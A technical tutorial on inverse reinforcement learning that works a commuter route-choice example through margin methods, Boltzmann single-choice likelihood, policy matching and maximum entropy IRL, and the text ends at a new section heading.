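# Inverse reinforcement learning as probabilistic inference, and what it means for a learned policy to agree with demonstrations

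## What inverse reinforcement learning asks and why probability enters

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function, which is a numerical score for outcomes, from recorded behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects a lot of it. Writing down the reward is often the hard part. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use driving as an example. A driver weighs speed, following distance, choice of lane, pedestrians and many other factors, and Abbeel and Ng, though competent drivers, did not believe they could confidently put numbers on the trade-offs. Recording a few minutes of driving is much easier. The person or system recorded is called the *demonstrator*.

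Ng and Russell (2000) set out three early methods in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes a later use, in which helicopter aerobatics were learned from a pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) say the largest published application they know of is in Google Maps. Engineers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved a global measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Economists have long used much the same mathematics to infer preferences from sequences of choices, under the name dynamic discrete choice.

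The usual reason to infer a demonstrator's preferences instead of copying their actions is that preferences carry over to new situations. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, illustrate this with a robot that has to cross a city. If the robot has learned only to turn right at a particular junction, it has no basis for choosing a turn at a junction the demonstrator never reached, but if it has learned to prefer fast roads with few stop signs, it can plan a route anywhere. This only helps if the inferred preference is the right one, and most of the difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning is in finding the right one.

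### A commute as a Markov decision process

Most methods describe the demonstrator's situation as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, a reward and a discount factor. The next state depends only on the current state and action.

A driver chooses one of three roads to work each morning. The motorway takes 10 minutes when clear and 30 when jammed, and it jams one morning in five.

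| Road | Average minutes | Toll in dollars | Average reward at −1 per minute and −1 per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 14 | 4 | −18 |
| Main road | 18 | 2 | −20 |
| Back streets | 22 | 0 | −22 |

The *states* are home, clear motorway, jammed motorway, main road, back streets and work. At home the *actions* are the three roads; after that the driver can only drive on. The *reward* is a penalty for time and toll, applied while the driver is on the road. A *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks rewards that come later. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a penalty of 10 one step ahead counts as 9. A commute soon ends, so we can use $\gamma = 1$ here, which simplifies the arithmetic.

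A *trajectory* is one complete sequence of states and actions, such as home, take the motorway, jammed motorway, drive on, work. Its *return* is the total reward along it, which is −34 in this example. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, a driver's policy could be to always take the motorway, or to toss a coin between the motorway and the back streets.

The *action value* $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following some policy afterwards. The *state value* $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the policy also picks the first action. The Bellman equation ties them together:

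$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s').$$

For the motorway this gives $0 + 0.8 \times (-14) + 0.2 \times (-34) = -18$. The state value at home is therefore −18 for a driver who always takes the best road and −20 for the coin-tosser.

### The inverse problem and its trivial answer

In the inverse problem, the reward is unknown. The inputs are a set of demonstrated trajectories (or, in Ng and Russell's simplest case, the demonstrator's entire policy), the transition probabilities, which most methods take as known, and a class of rewards to search, such as all weighted sums of minutes and tolls. The output is a reward, a policy, or both. Arora and Doshi reduce many of the methods to one loop: guess a reward, solve for the behaviour it implies, compare that behaviour with the demonstrations, adjust the guess and repeat. Most of the computing time goes to solving a full forward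 problem on each pass.

The loop can stop at a useless answer, a reward of zero everywhere. Every action value is then zero, so every road is equally good and whatever the demonstrator did was optimal. Ng and Russell characterised the full set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal, and zero belongs to that set for every policy.

Even if we exclude the zero reward, many rewards can explain the same behaviour. Suppose the driver takes the motorway every morning. If each minute carries a penalty of 1, any penalty per toll dollar below 2 explains this choice, including zero. Observing more mornings on the same roads cannot narrow the range. But the exact penalty matters if the motorway toll rises to 12 dollars, because a driver who minds a dollar as much as a minute moves to the main road, while a driver who is indifferent to tolls stays on the motorway. More generally, Cao, Cohen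 and Szpruch (2021) state that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward.

### Equal returns without the right reward

Abbeel and Ng's way out was to stop insisting on the reward. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of features that the designer can measure, $R^*(s) = w^* \cdot \phi(s)$, with unknown weights $w^*$. The *feature expectations* of a policy, $\mu(\pi)$, are the average discounted totals of each feature along its trajectories:

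$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \,\Big|\, \pi\right].$$

Because the reward is linear, the policy's expected return is just $w^* \cdot \mu(\pi)$. Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore earn the same return, whatever the weights are. If the match is only approximate, the gap stays small. Writing $\mu_E$ for the demonstrator's feature expectations, and scaling the weights so that their absolute values sum to at most 1,

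$$|w^* \cdot \mu(\pi) - w^* \cdot \mu_E| \le \|w^*\|_2 \, \|\mu(\pi) - \mu_E\|_2 \le \varepsilon$$

whenever the two vectors of feature expectations lie within $\varepsilon$ of each other. No step requires anyone to know $w^*$.

Abbeel and Ng turned this into an algorithm that starts from any policy. Each round finds the weights under which the demonstrator most outperforms every policy found so far, solves for the best policy under those weights, and adds it to the collection. The algorithm stops when no weights leave the demonstrator more than $\varepsilon$ ahead. At that point some mixture of the collected policies nearly matches the demonstrator's features. Running a mixture means picking one policy at random at the start and following it throughout. The weights from the last round are a by-product, and Abbeel and Ng state that these may not be the demonstrator's.

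The number of trajectories that suffices depends on the number of features $k$, not on the number of states. It is $\frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$, where $\delta$ is the tolerated chance of failure. For ten features, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\varepsilon = 1$ (a tenth of the largest possible return) and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 12,000 trajectories. That is a worst-case figure, and far fewer were enough in the experiments. On a 128 by 128 grid with 64 features, the method approached the demonstrator's performance with many fewer trajectories than three methods that copied actions.

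In a driving simulator, the method reproduced five driving styles, at least by eye, from two minutes of demonstration. One style was to hit as many cars as possible. That demonstrator spent 47 per cent of the discounted time in the right-hand lane and the learned policy spent 58 per cent, so the match was loose, and the authors had picked the policy by inspection. The weight on collisions was positive, as expected for a driver trying to hit cars.

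The guarantee weakens if the true reward includes something outside the feature list, because the shortfall can then grow in proportion to the largest amount the features miss. It also holds only for the transition probabilities used in the calculation, so it no longer applies if the roads change. And more than one policy can match the same features. In the commute, always taking the main road averages 18 minutes and 2 dollars, and so does tossing a coin between the motorway and the back streets, so no weighting of minutes and dollars can separate the two policies. But the coin-tosser sits in a half-hour jam one morning in ten and the main-road driver never does, which would matter a great deal to anyone who must not be late.

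In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) objected that many policies share the same feature totals. They added that matching imperfect demonstrations may require a mixture of policies, and that many mixtures will match. Abbeel and Ng gave no rule for choosing among them. Ziebart and colleagues chose the matching distribution with the most entropy.

### Choosing a reward by its margin

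Choosing a single reward requires a way to rank the candidates. Ng and Russell used a linear program that requires the demonstrated policy to be optimal and maximises the gap in value between the best action and the next best, summed over states, minus a penalty on large rewards. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) add that the reward needs an upper bound, since otherwise doubling it doubles the gap. A reward of zero everywhere has no gap, so it scores lower than any reward whose total gap exceeds its penalty.

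This is a heuristic, and it can choose odd rewards, as the commute shows. For the driver who always uses the motorway, with both weights capped at 1 in size and no penalty, the widest margin belongs to a reward under which the driver dislikes travel time and enjoys paying tolls, because the motorway has the highest toll. The data don't rule this reward out, but nobody would call it the natural reading.

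Noisy demonstrations cause a worse problem. The main road is exactly halfway between the other two on both features, so no weights make it better than both. If a driver always takes it, perhaps for the view, a margin method cannot find a positive margin. According to Ziebart and colleagues, this happens often, either because people behave imperfectly or because the model leaves out part of what they respond to. They were criticizing maximum margin planning, a 2006 method by Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich that requires a wider margin over policies less like the demonstrator's.

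Gammelli and colleagues judge the method more favorably. They point out that its slack variables allow violations of the margin in exchange for a penalty, so it can return an informative reward even when the demonstrator is suboptimal. That is a fair correction, but slack doesn't solve the problem of the main-road driver. If the two other roads count as equally different from the main road, the method minimizes its objective by incurring the slack penalty and setting both weights to zero.

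### What a probability model adds

The problem comes from assuming that demonstrators always take the best action. Suppose the driver takes the motorway on eight mornings out of ten and the back streets on the other two. Under this assumption, any reward that makes the motorway strictly better contradicts the record, and only rewards that rate the two routes equally are consistent with it. A probabilistic method relaxes this assumption and considers how likely a demonstrator with a given reward would be to behave this way.

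There are two good reasons to treat choices as random. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a model that treats suboptimal actions as random mistakes, so every demonstration has a nonzero probability. Rawat and Rust report a different interpretation from economics, in which the demonstrator chooses optimally but has information the observer lacks. For example, a driver responding to a traffic report will look erratic to an observer who hasn't heard it.

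Suppose a model predicts that a driver who cares mostly about time takes the motorway with probability 0.8, and that a driver who also minds tolls takes it with probability 0.5. Both take the back streets otherwise. The *likelihood* of a reward is the probability of the recorded behaviour under that reward. For ten mornings in their actual order, eight on the motorway and two on the back streets, the likelihood is $0.8^8 \times 0.2^2 \approx 0.0067$ for the first driver's reward and $0.5^{10} \approx 0.00098$ for the second's, a ratio of nearly seven to one.

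A *prior* is the probability assigned to each reward before looking at the data, and a *posterior* is the probability afterwards, proportional to prior times likelihood. For the time-minded driver, a prior of 50 per cent gives a posterior of 87 per cent, and a prior of 20 per cent gives 63 per cent. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a method on this update that outputs a full distribution over rewards.

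*Entropy* measures how unpredictable a distribution is. It is zero for a driver who always takes the same road, one bit for an even split between two roads, and about 0.72 bits for the eight-to-two split.

*Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures how badly one distribution stands in for another. It is the average, under the true distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of true to predicted probability. If an even split is used to predict the eight-to-two driver, the divergence is about 0.28 bits per morning. The order of the distributions matters, since swapping them gives 0.32. If the prediction gives zero probability to something that happens, the divergence is infinite, which is the earlier problem with strict optimality expressed as a number. Maximising likelihood is equivalent to minimising the divergence from the observed frequencies to the predicted ones.

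### Three meanings of "consistent"

The literature uses one word for three properties that have little to do with each other.

*Policy consistency* means that the policy implied by the inferred reward agrees with the demonstrations under a stated criterion. If the criterion is how often the driver above takes each road, a reward meets it when the implied policy takes the motorway on 80 per cent of mornings.

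*Bellman consistency* is a matter of internal bookkeeping: action values must equal the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of what follows. A zero reward with zero action values passes perfectly and explains nothing about the driver. Nor does a small error in the Bellman equation guarantee accurate values when $\gamma$ is close to 1. Rawat and Rust note that shifting every state value by a constant $C$ produces an error of only $(1-\gamma)C$, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ values that are all wrong by 100 leave an error of 1. (The best action stays the same, since all the options shift together.)

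An estimate is *statistically consistent* if it approaches the true value as data accumulate. For example, the observed share of motorway mornings is a statistically consistent estimate of how often the driver takes the motorway. The driver's dislike of tolls may have no such estimate, because several rewards may predict the same share however many mornings are recorded.

Policy consistency is the property that varies most from method to method, because the criterion varies. A method may ask the learned policy to match any of these:

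- **Single choices:** in each state, the policy takes each action as often as the demonstrator does.
- **Feature expectations:** the average total of each feature along the policy's trajectories equals the demonstrator's.
- **Trajectory distribution:** each complete sequence of states and actions is as probable under the policy as under the demonstrator.
- **Occupancy measure:** the policy visits each state-action pair as often as the demonstrator does, with later visits discounted.

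The main-road driver and the coin-tosser agree on feature expectations and on none of the other three.

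## Scoring a reward by single choices

The simplest probabilistic method checks a reward against the demonstrations one choice at a time. Given a candidate reward, it solves for the optimal action values $Q^*(s,a)$, which assume perfect choices after the first action:

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a').$$

The method then supposes that demonstrators favour actions with higher values without always taking the best one. In the *Boltzmann choice model*, an action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its value times a *rationality coefficient* $\beta$:

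$$\pi_r(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta Q^*(s,a))}{\sum_{b} \exp(\beta Q^*(s,b))}.$$

For the commuter who minds a minute as much as a dollar, the motorway has a value of −18, the main road −20 and the back streets −22. At $\beta = 0$, each road has probability one third. At $\beta = 0.5$, the probabilities are 67 per cent for the motorway, 24 per cent for the main road and 9 per cent for the back streets. At $\beta = 2$, the motorway's probability rises to 98 per cent. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) describes this model of the demonstrator as one of the most common in the field.

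The likelihood of a reward is the product of these probabilities over every state-action pair in the record:

$$p(\mathcal{D} \mid r) = \prod_{(s,a) \in \mathcal{D}} \pi_r(a \mid s).$$

Multiplying the probabilities of single choices is valid only if the choices are independent once we know the reward. Ramachandran and Amir justify this independence by assuming the demonstrator follows one fixed policy throughout. They also assume the demonstrator is trying to collect reward, not exploring. A driver who has just moved to town and is still trying out roads violates both assumptions.

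The full probability of a trajectory also includes the probability of each transition, such as the one-in-five chance of a jam. These probabilities don't depend on what the driver wants, so they cancel when we compare the likelihoods of two rewards. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) leaves them out for this reason. We still need the transition probabilities to compute $Q^*$.

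Ramachandran and Amir wrote the likelihood slightly differently, as $\frac{1}{Z}\exp\left(\alpha \sum_i Q^*(s_i,a_i)\right)$, where $\alpha$ replaces $\beta$ and represents confidence in the demonstrator. They didn't specify $Z$, and they dropped it in a proof about the speed of their algorithm. If $Z$ doesn't depend on the reward, adding 1 to every reward raises the score without making any choice more likely, because every $Q^*$ rises by 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$. Taken literally, the formula would then give the highest score to the largest reward allowed in every state, whatever the demonstrator did. Bajgar and colleagues divide by a sum over actions in each state, as in the formula above, so the added constant cancels.

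### Climbing the likelihood

Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, fit the reward by maximum likelihood. They write it as a weighted sum of features, start from random weights and repeatedly move the weights in the direction that most increases the log-likelihood. Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012), in *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out that direction for the model with $Q^*$. One observed choice of $a$ in state $s$ contributes, for the weight on feature $k$,

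$$\beta\left(\Phi_k(s,a) - \sum_b \pi_r(b \mid s)\,\Phi_k(s,b)\right),$$

where $\Phi_k(s,a)$ is the expected discounted total of feature $k$ after taking $a$ and then acting optimally. Each choice therefore pushes the weights towards whatever the chosen action leads to, and away from what the model expected.

If the commuter's weights start at zero, all three roads are equally likely, and the expected trip takes 18 minutes and costs 2 dollars. The motorway averages 14 minutes and 4 dollars. Observing one morning on the motorway therefore lowers the weight on minutes, which is sensible, but raises the weight on tolls, as if the driver liked paying them. The margin method made the same mistake, and maximizing the likelihood does not prevent it. If the driver takes the motorway every morning, there is no best fit, because larger weights always bring the likelihood closer to 1. Ratia and colleagues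 prevent this by requiring the weights to be non-negative and to sum to 1.

The maximum in the equation for $Q^*$ creates kinks in the values wherever two actions tie. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues remove these kinks by replacing the maximum with an average of the action values, weighted by the Boltzmann probabilities. Their values are therefore not strictly $Q^*$, and their paper leaves open whether the calculation converges over an infinite horizon.

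One illustration of the method uses a five-by-five grid with puddles and a single demonstrated path that reaches the goal without touching a puddle. The fitted reward is highest at the goal and lower for puddles than for dry ground, and it gives the path a probability of 0.17. But the path was also one of many shortest routes, so the demonstrator might have missed the puddles by luck. Maximum likelihood selects the reward that makes the alternatives worse, which amounts to guessing from one path that the demonstrator avoided the puddles deliberately.

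### Squared errors and rare states

*Policy matching* uses the same Boltzmann policy but a different measure of fit. Neu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, a paper first presented in 2007, look for the reward that minimises

$$\sum_s \hat\mu(s) \sum_a \left(\pi_r(a \mid s) - \hat\pi(a \mid s)\right)^2,$$

where $\hat\mu(s)$ is the share of the demonstrator's time spent in state $s$ and $\hat\pi(a \mid s)$ is how often the demonstrator took action $a$ there.

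Part of their motive was a flaw in feature matching. Whether two sets of feature expectations count as close depends on the units. If we record travel time in hours instead of minutes, a ten-minute mismatch shrinks from 10 to 0.17, though it matters just as much to the driver. Action probabilities avoid this problem because they have no units. In grid worlds with random noise added to the features, the best version of policy matching had an error of 0.016, against 0.247 for Abbeel and Ng's margin algorithm. The comparison used policy matching's own squared error, so some of that advantage was built in.

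Ratia and colleagues show that maximum likelihood has the same structure. It maximises

$$\sum_s \hat\mu(s) \sum_a \hat\pi(a \mid s) \log \pi_r(a \mid s),$$

which amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence in each state, again in proportion to visits. Both methods give a state nobody visited a weight of zero. They part ways over states that the demonstrator visited only occasionally. Suppose 99 per cent of visits are to a common state, where the demonstrator takes one of two actions 80 per cent of the time. The other 1 per cent are to a rare state, where the demonstrator always takes the same one of two actions.

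| Mistake in the fitted policy | Squared-error cost | Divergence cost (natural logs) |
|---|---|---|
| Common state: 0.7 instead of 0.8 | 0.020 | 0.025 |
| Rare state: 0.001 instead of 1 | 0.020 | 0.069 |
| Rare state: 0.000001 instead of 1 | 0.020 | 0.138 |

Policy matching penalizes a modest error in the common state about as much as near-total failure in the rare one. Maximum likelihood penalizes the failure in the rare state much more heavily, and its penalty has no upper limit. This becomes a drawback if the demonstrator made the rare choice by accident, because maximum likelihood will distort the reward to fit it.

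Ratia and colleagues tested both methods on a simulated sailing problem, in which sailing into the wind carries a weight of −100,000 and every other feature a weight between −1 and −4. One version of policy matching and one version of maximum likelihood each chose the demonstrator's action in 93.9 per cent of states. The policy-matching version had a return of −416, while the maximum-likelihood version had the same return as the demonstrator, −11.76. A few wrong turns into the wind accounted for most of the loss. So the share of states in which a policy agrees with the demonstrator is a poor guide to its return. The result also favours maximum likelihood, but the extreme penalty inflates the gap in returns, and Ratia and colleagues think sampling noise may explain some of it. In their less punishing grid worlds, the two methods performed almost equally well. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues also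 found that maximum likelihood did best of seven methods, including policy matching, on a 16-by-16 grid with 30 or more trajectories.

### Two choices out of three

Take one state with two actions. The demonstrator visits it three times and picks action 1 twice. If $p$ is the model's probability of action 1, the likelihood is $p^2(1-p)$, which peaks at $p = 2/3$. (Policy matching gives the same answer. The two methods disagree only when no reward in the class fits every state exactly.) Writing $\Delta$ for the value of action 1 minus the value of action 2, the Boltzmann model makes the odds of action 1 equal to $\exp(\beta\Delta)$, so

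$$\exp(\beta\Delta) = 2, \qquad \beta\Delta = \ln 2 \approx 0.69.$$

The data determine only the product of $\beta$ and the reward gap. A gap of 0.69 with $\beta = 1$ fits as well as a gap of 6.9 with $\beta = 0.1$, so we cannot tell from the data whether the demonstrator cares a little and chooses carefully or cares a lot and chooses sloppily.

Observing more visits or more states doesn't separate the scale of the reward from $\beta$. Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies every $Q^*$ by 10, and dividing $\beta$ by 10 then restores every probability in the model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (2018) notes that under this model a demonstrator's apparent skill rises with the size of the assumed reward, so the modeller has to readjust $\beta$ to compensate.

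The usual response is to pick a value for $\beta$. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues used 0.5. With $\beta$, the discount factor and the transition probabilities fixed, a complete Boltzmann policy determines the reward's scale. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the reward can then vary only in how it is distributed across time and across possible next states. But the assumed $\beta$ sets that scale, so assuming half the true value makes the inferred reward twice as large.

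Not knowing the reward's scale is often harmless, because the best policy is the same for a reward and for ten times that reward, and ratios such as dollars per minute don't depend on $\beta$. The scale matters when someone adds the inferred reward to another term, such as a fuel penalty, or compares two people. If we fit rewards to a careful driver and a careless one using the same $\beta$, the careful driver will seem to care more about getting to work.

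### Noisy now, perfect afterwards

The model is inconsistent because it treats the demonstrator's current choice as noisy but uses $Q^*$, which assumes that every later choice will be optimal. Rawat and Rust point this out about Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood, which treats randomness as error that the demonstrator ignores when planning.

Suppose a driver with $\beta = 0.2$ per minute can take a route that always lasts 11 minutes, or one that lasts 10 minutes with the right turn at a junction and 20 with the wrong one. The model predicts that this driver will turn correctly 88 per cent of the time, so the second route averages 11.2 minutes. But $Q^*$ is calculated as if the driver always turns correctly, so it counts the second route as 10 minutes, and the model predicts that the driver will take it 55 per cent of the time. Under this model, a driver who usually takes the 11-minute route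 because they know they sometimes miss the turn will seem to dislike the other road.

How much this matters depends on the noise. At $\beta = 2$ the driver almost never misses the turn, so the contradiction has no visible effect. The model may also fairly describe people who plan as if they won't make mistakes. The averaging in Babeş-Vroman and colleagues' version happens to remove the problem, since it scores the junction by the average reward the noisy driver will get. The more common remedy is soft values, which replace the maximum with a log-sum-exp. Rawat and Rust also trace label bias, a tendency to favour paths with fewer branches, to turning values into probabilities one state at a time.

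### What a reward adds to copied choices

*Behavioural cloning* learns to predict actions from states directly, without inferring a reward. In the example above, it gives action 1 a probability of 2/3. No reward can match the recorded choices better than a table of their frequencies does, so a good fit to single choices is not a reason to infer a reward.

A sufficiently flexible reward can simply encode that table. In every state, the most frequent action gets a reward of 0, and any other action gets the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency to that of the most frequent one. In the example, the rewards are 0 and −0.69. The best possible future is then always worth 0, so $Q^*$ equals the immediate reward, and with $\beta = 1$ the Boltzmann policy reproduces every observed frequency. Rawat and Rust give a similar reward for models with soft values, and note that it fits perfectly without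 being the true reward.

Restricting the reward to features that many states share lets a robot plan at a junction the demonstrator never reached. Vroman (2014), in *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warns that methods that learn a separate reward for each state will be inaccurate wherever there are no demonstrations.

A reward also predicts how choices change when the environment does. Suppose the back streets are closed, and the driver takes the motorway on two mornings in three and the main road on the rest. Roadworks then raise the chance of a motorway jam from 20 to 60 per cent, so the motorway averages 22 minutes instead of 14. The clone still predicts the motorway on two mornings in three. The fitted reward predicts it on one morning in nine if the driver minds a dollar as much as a minute, and on one in three if the driver is indifferent to tolls. Both rewards fit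 the original mornings equally well, and changing $\beta$ with a matching change of scale alters neither prediction. Both correctly predict that the driver will use the motorway less often, but the size of the predicted drop depends on the toll weight, which the demonstrations don't determine.

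## Scoring a reward by whole trajectories

The single-choice likelihood breaks a trip into separate decisions and multiplies their probabilities. *Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning* instead assigns one probability to each complete trajectory. It starts from Abbeel and Ng's idea of matching feature expectations, a condition that very different models can satisfy. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) imagine a driver whose trips over a month add up to 136.3 miles of interstate and 12 bridge crossings. A model could match those totals by driving in circles on the interstate for 136 miles and crossing 12 bridges on one trip, then avoiding interstates and bridges on all the others.

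Ziebart and colleagues choose the distribution with the most entropy among those that match the demonstrations' average feature counts, because any other choice would favour some trajectories over others without a basis in the features.

### From matched averages to exponentiated reward

Assume a deterministic environment, where each action has one certain outcome. Let $f_\tau$ be the feature totals along trajectory $\tau$ and $\tilde f$ the demonstrator's average totals. The problem is to choose probabilities $P(\tau)$ that maximise

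$$-\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log P(\tau) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_\tau P(\tau) f_\tau = \tilde f, \quad \sum_\tau P(\tau) = 1.$$

A Lagrange multiplier puts a price on breaking a constraint, which turns the problem into a search for the stationary point of a single expression. With a vector of multipliers $\theta$ for the features and a multiplier $\lambda$ for the total probability, that expression is

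$$-\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log P(\tau) + \theta \cdot \Big(\sum_\tau P(\tau) f_\tau - \tilde f\Big) + \lambda\Big(\sum_\tau P(\tau) - 1\Big).$$

Setting its derivative with respect to each $P(\tau)$ to zero gives $-\log P(\tau) - 1 + \theta \cdot f_\tau + \lambda = 0$, and therefore

$$P(\tau) = \frac{\exp(\theta \cdot f_\tau)}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\tau'} \exp(\theta \cdot f_{\tau'}).$$

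$Z(\theta)$ is the *partition function*, the sum that makes the probabilities add to one. $\theta \cdot f_\tau$ is the trajectory's total reward under a linear reward with weights $\theta$, so a trajectory's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The original problem contained no reward, and the weights entered as Lagrange multipliers on its constraints. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally probable, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the probability by about 2.7. The model needs no separate rationality coefficient, because scaling up the weights has the same effect as raising the coefficient.

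We can try this on the commute if we treat the motorway as always taking its average of 14 minutes. A driver who takes the motorway on eight mornings out of ten and the back streets on the other two averages 15.6 minutes and 3.20 dollars. The maximum entropy distribution with those averages is 68 per cent motorway, 24 per cent main road and 8 per cent back streets. The model therefore gives the main road a probability of almost one in four, though the driver never took it. The method scores whole trajectories, but it guarantees only that the learned policy matches the demonstrations in its average features. To match how often the driver takes the main road, a modeller has to add a feature for it.

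### The same answer from maximum likelihood

Suppose someone ignores entropy and simply assumes that trajectories follow the exponential formula. The average log-likelihood of the demonstrations is then

$$L(\theta) = \theta \cdot \tilde f - \log Z(\theta).$$

Differentiating $\log Z(\theta)$ brings down a factor of $f_\tau$ from each exponential, which leaves the model's own expected features:

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde f - \sum_\tau P(\tau) f_\tau.$$

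The gradient of the log-likelihood is the demonstrated feature totals minus the expected ones. It is zero exactly when the two match, so maximum likelihood and maximum entropy give the same distribution. Any local maximum of this log-likelihood is also a global maximum. With the single-choice likelihood, by contrast, gradient ascent can get stuck at a local maximum that is not global, as Ziebart, Maas and colleagues point out in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*.

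For the commuter, zero weights again predict an average of 18 minutes and 2 dollars. The gradient is therefore −2.4 for minutes and +1.2 for tolls, and following it to convergence gives weights of −0.21 per minute and +0.11 per dollar. The commuter again appears to enjoy paying tolls. Weights of −0.53 on both features give the same probabilities, because on these three roads saving two minutes always costs a dollar. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) states that the method leads to a unique reward. The distribution is unique, but the weights are unique only if no weighted sum of the features is the same for every trajectory.

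If the driver takes the motorway every morning, the weights can also grow without bound, as they did in the single-choice model. To prevent this, Ziebart and colleagues suggest matching the demonstrator's averages only approximately, since a finite sample only estimates them. Allowing that slack is equivalent to penalising the absolute values of the weights.

### Why choose the most random match

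The appeal to "no extra preferences" is rather vague. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, give a more precise justification, which they trace to work by Topsøe in 1979. A forecaster knows only the driver's average minutes and tolls, and must announce a probability for each road. The forecaster's *log loss* is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the road the driver actually takes. The maximum entropy distribution has the smallest worst-case expected loss.

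Under the maximum entropy forecast, the loss on trajectory $\tau$ is $\log Z(\theta) - \theta \cdot f_\tau$. Its expected value depends only on the average of $f_\tau$, which the forecaster knows, so the forecast does equally well against every driver with those averages. In the example, the expected loss is 1.16 bits whether the driver splits eight to two between the motorway and the back streets or six to four between the motorway and the main road. Any other forecast has a higher expected loss if the driver follows the maximum entropy distribution, because expected loss is lowest when the forecast matches the driver's distribution. Its worst-case expected loss is therefore higher. Forecasting the eight-to-two split would give an expected loss of only 0.72 bits against the first driver, but an infinite one against the second.

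This is a good argument for a forecaster who has only the averages. Someone with a record of all ten mornings knows more, and has some reason to doubt the 24 per cent for the main road. Grünwald and Dawid neither advocate nor criticise maximum entropy, but they warn that worst-case reasoning has problems and that maximum entropy can conflict with Bayesian updating. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) point out in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* that the guarantee also fails for the 2008 method's treatment of random transitions.

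### Adding up routes without listing them

Computing the gradient requires the model's expected features, which are a sum over every trajectory. The number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length, so listing them all is impossible for a real city. Dynamic programming computes the same sum by working one road at a time.

Suppose a small map has three routes from A to B. One road runs directly from A to B and has a reward of −2. Another runs from A to a junction C and has a reward of −1. From C, two roads continue to B, each with a reward of −1. All three routes therefore have a total reward of −2.

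The *backward pass* computes $Z_s$, the sum of exponentiated rewards over all ways of getting from $s$ to the destination. It starts with $Z = 1$ at the destination and 0 everywhere else, and repeats

$$Z_{s,a} = e^{r(s,a)} Z_{s'}, \qquad Z_s = \sum_a Z_{s,a},$$

where $s'$ is the state that action $a$ leads to. This gives $Z_C = 2e^{-1} \approx 0.74$ and $Z_A = e^{-2} + e^{-1} \times 2e^{-1} = 3e^{-2} \approx 0.41$.

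The *local action probabilities* are $P(a \mid s) = Z_{s,a}/Z_s$. At A, the direct road has a probability of 1/3 and the road to C has a probability of 2/3. At C, each continuation has a probability of 1/2.

The *forward pass* starts with probability 1 at A and distributes it along the roads according to those local probabilities. Two thirds of it reaches C, and each of the three routes receives one third. The algorithm adds up the probability passing through each state to get the expected number of visits, then multiplies visits by features to get the expected feature totals for the gradient. It then adjusts the weights and starts again.

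The backward pass can fail on a map with loops. Suppose a junction has two loops that lead back to it, each with a reward of −0.5. Every extra lap doubles the number of routes but multiplies each route's weight by 0.61, so their total weight grows by 21 per cent per lap without limit. Ziebart and colleagues note that the partition function can diverge even when every reward is negative. In their taxi experiment, they summed over a fixed set of reasonably good routes. They did this mainly for speed, but it also limited the loops.

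### Where the roads fork

On the same map, the single-choice model gives the three routes unequal probabilities even though their rewards are equal. The best continuation from A is worth −2 whether the driver goes direct or via C, so each first move has probability 50 per cent. A driver who reaches C then chooses evenly between two roads, so each of those routes has probability 25 per cent. The trajectory model gives all three routes a probability of one third. The single-choice model also predicts a third each for the return trip if the three roads leave B separately.

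This is the label bias mentioned earlier. The single-choice model compares a route only with the alternatives at each fork, so the route loses probability at every fork. This can reverse the ranking. If the direct road's reward drops to −2.5, it is the worst of the three routes, yet with $\beta = 1$ the single-choice model still gives it 38 per cent and each of the others 31 per cent. The trajectory model gives it 23 per cent and each of the others 38 per cent.

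In a deterministic environment, the trajectory model's most probable route is the one with the highest reward. Software can therefore compute and store each road's reward once, then answer route requests with an ordinary shortest-path search, as *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes.

### Near-duplicate routes

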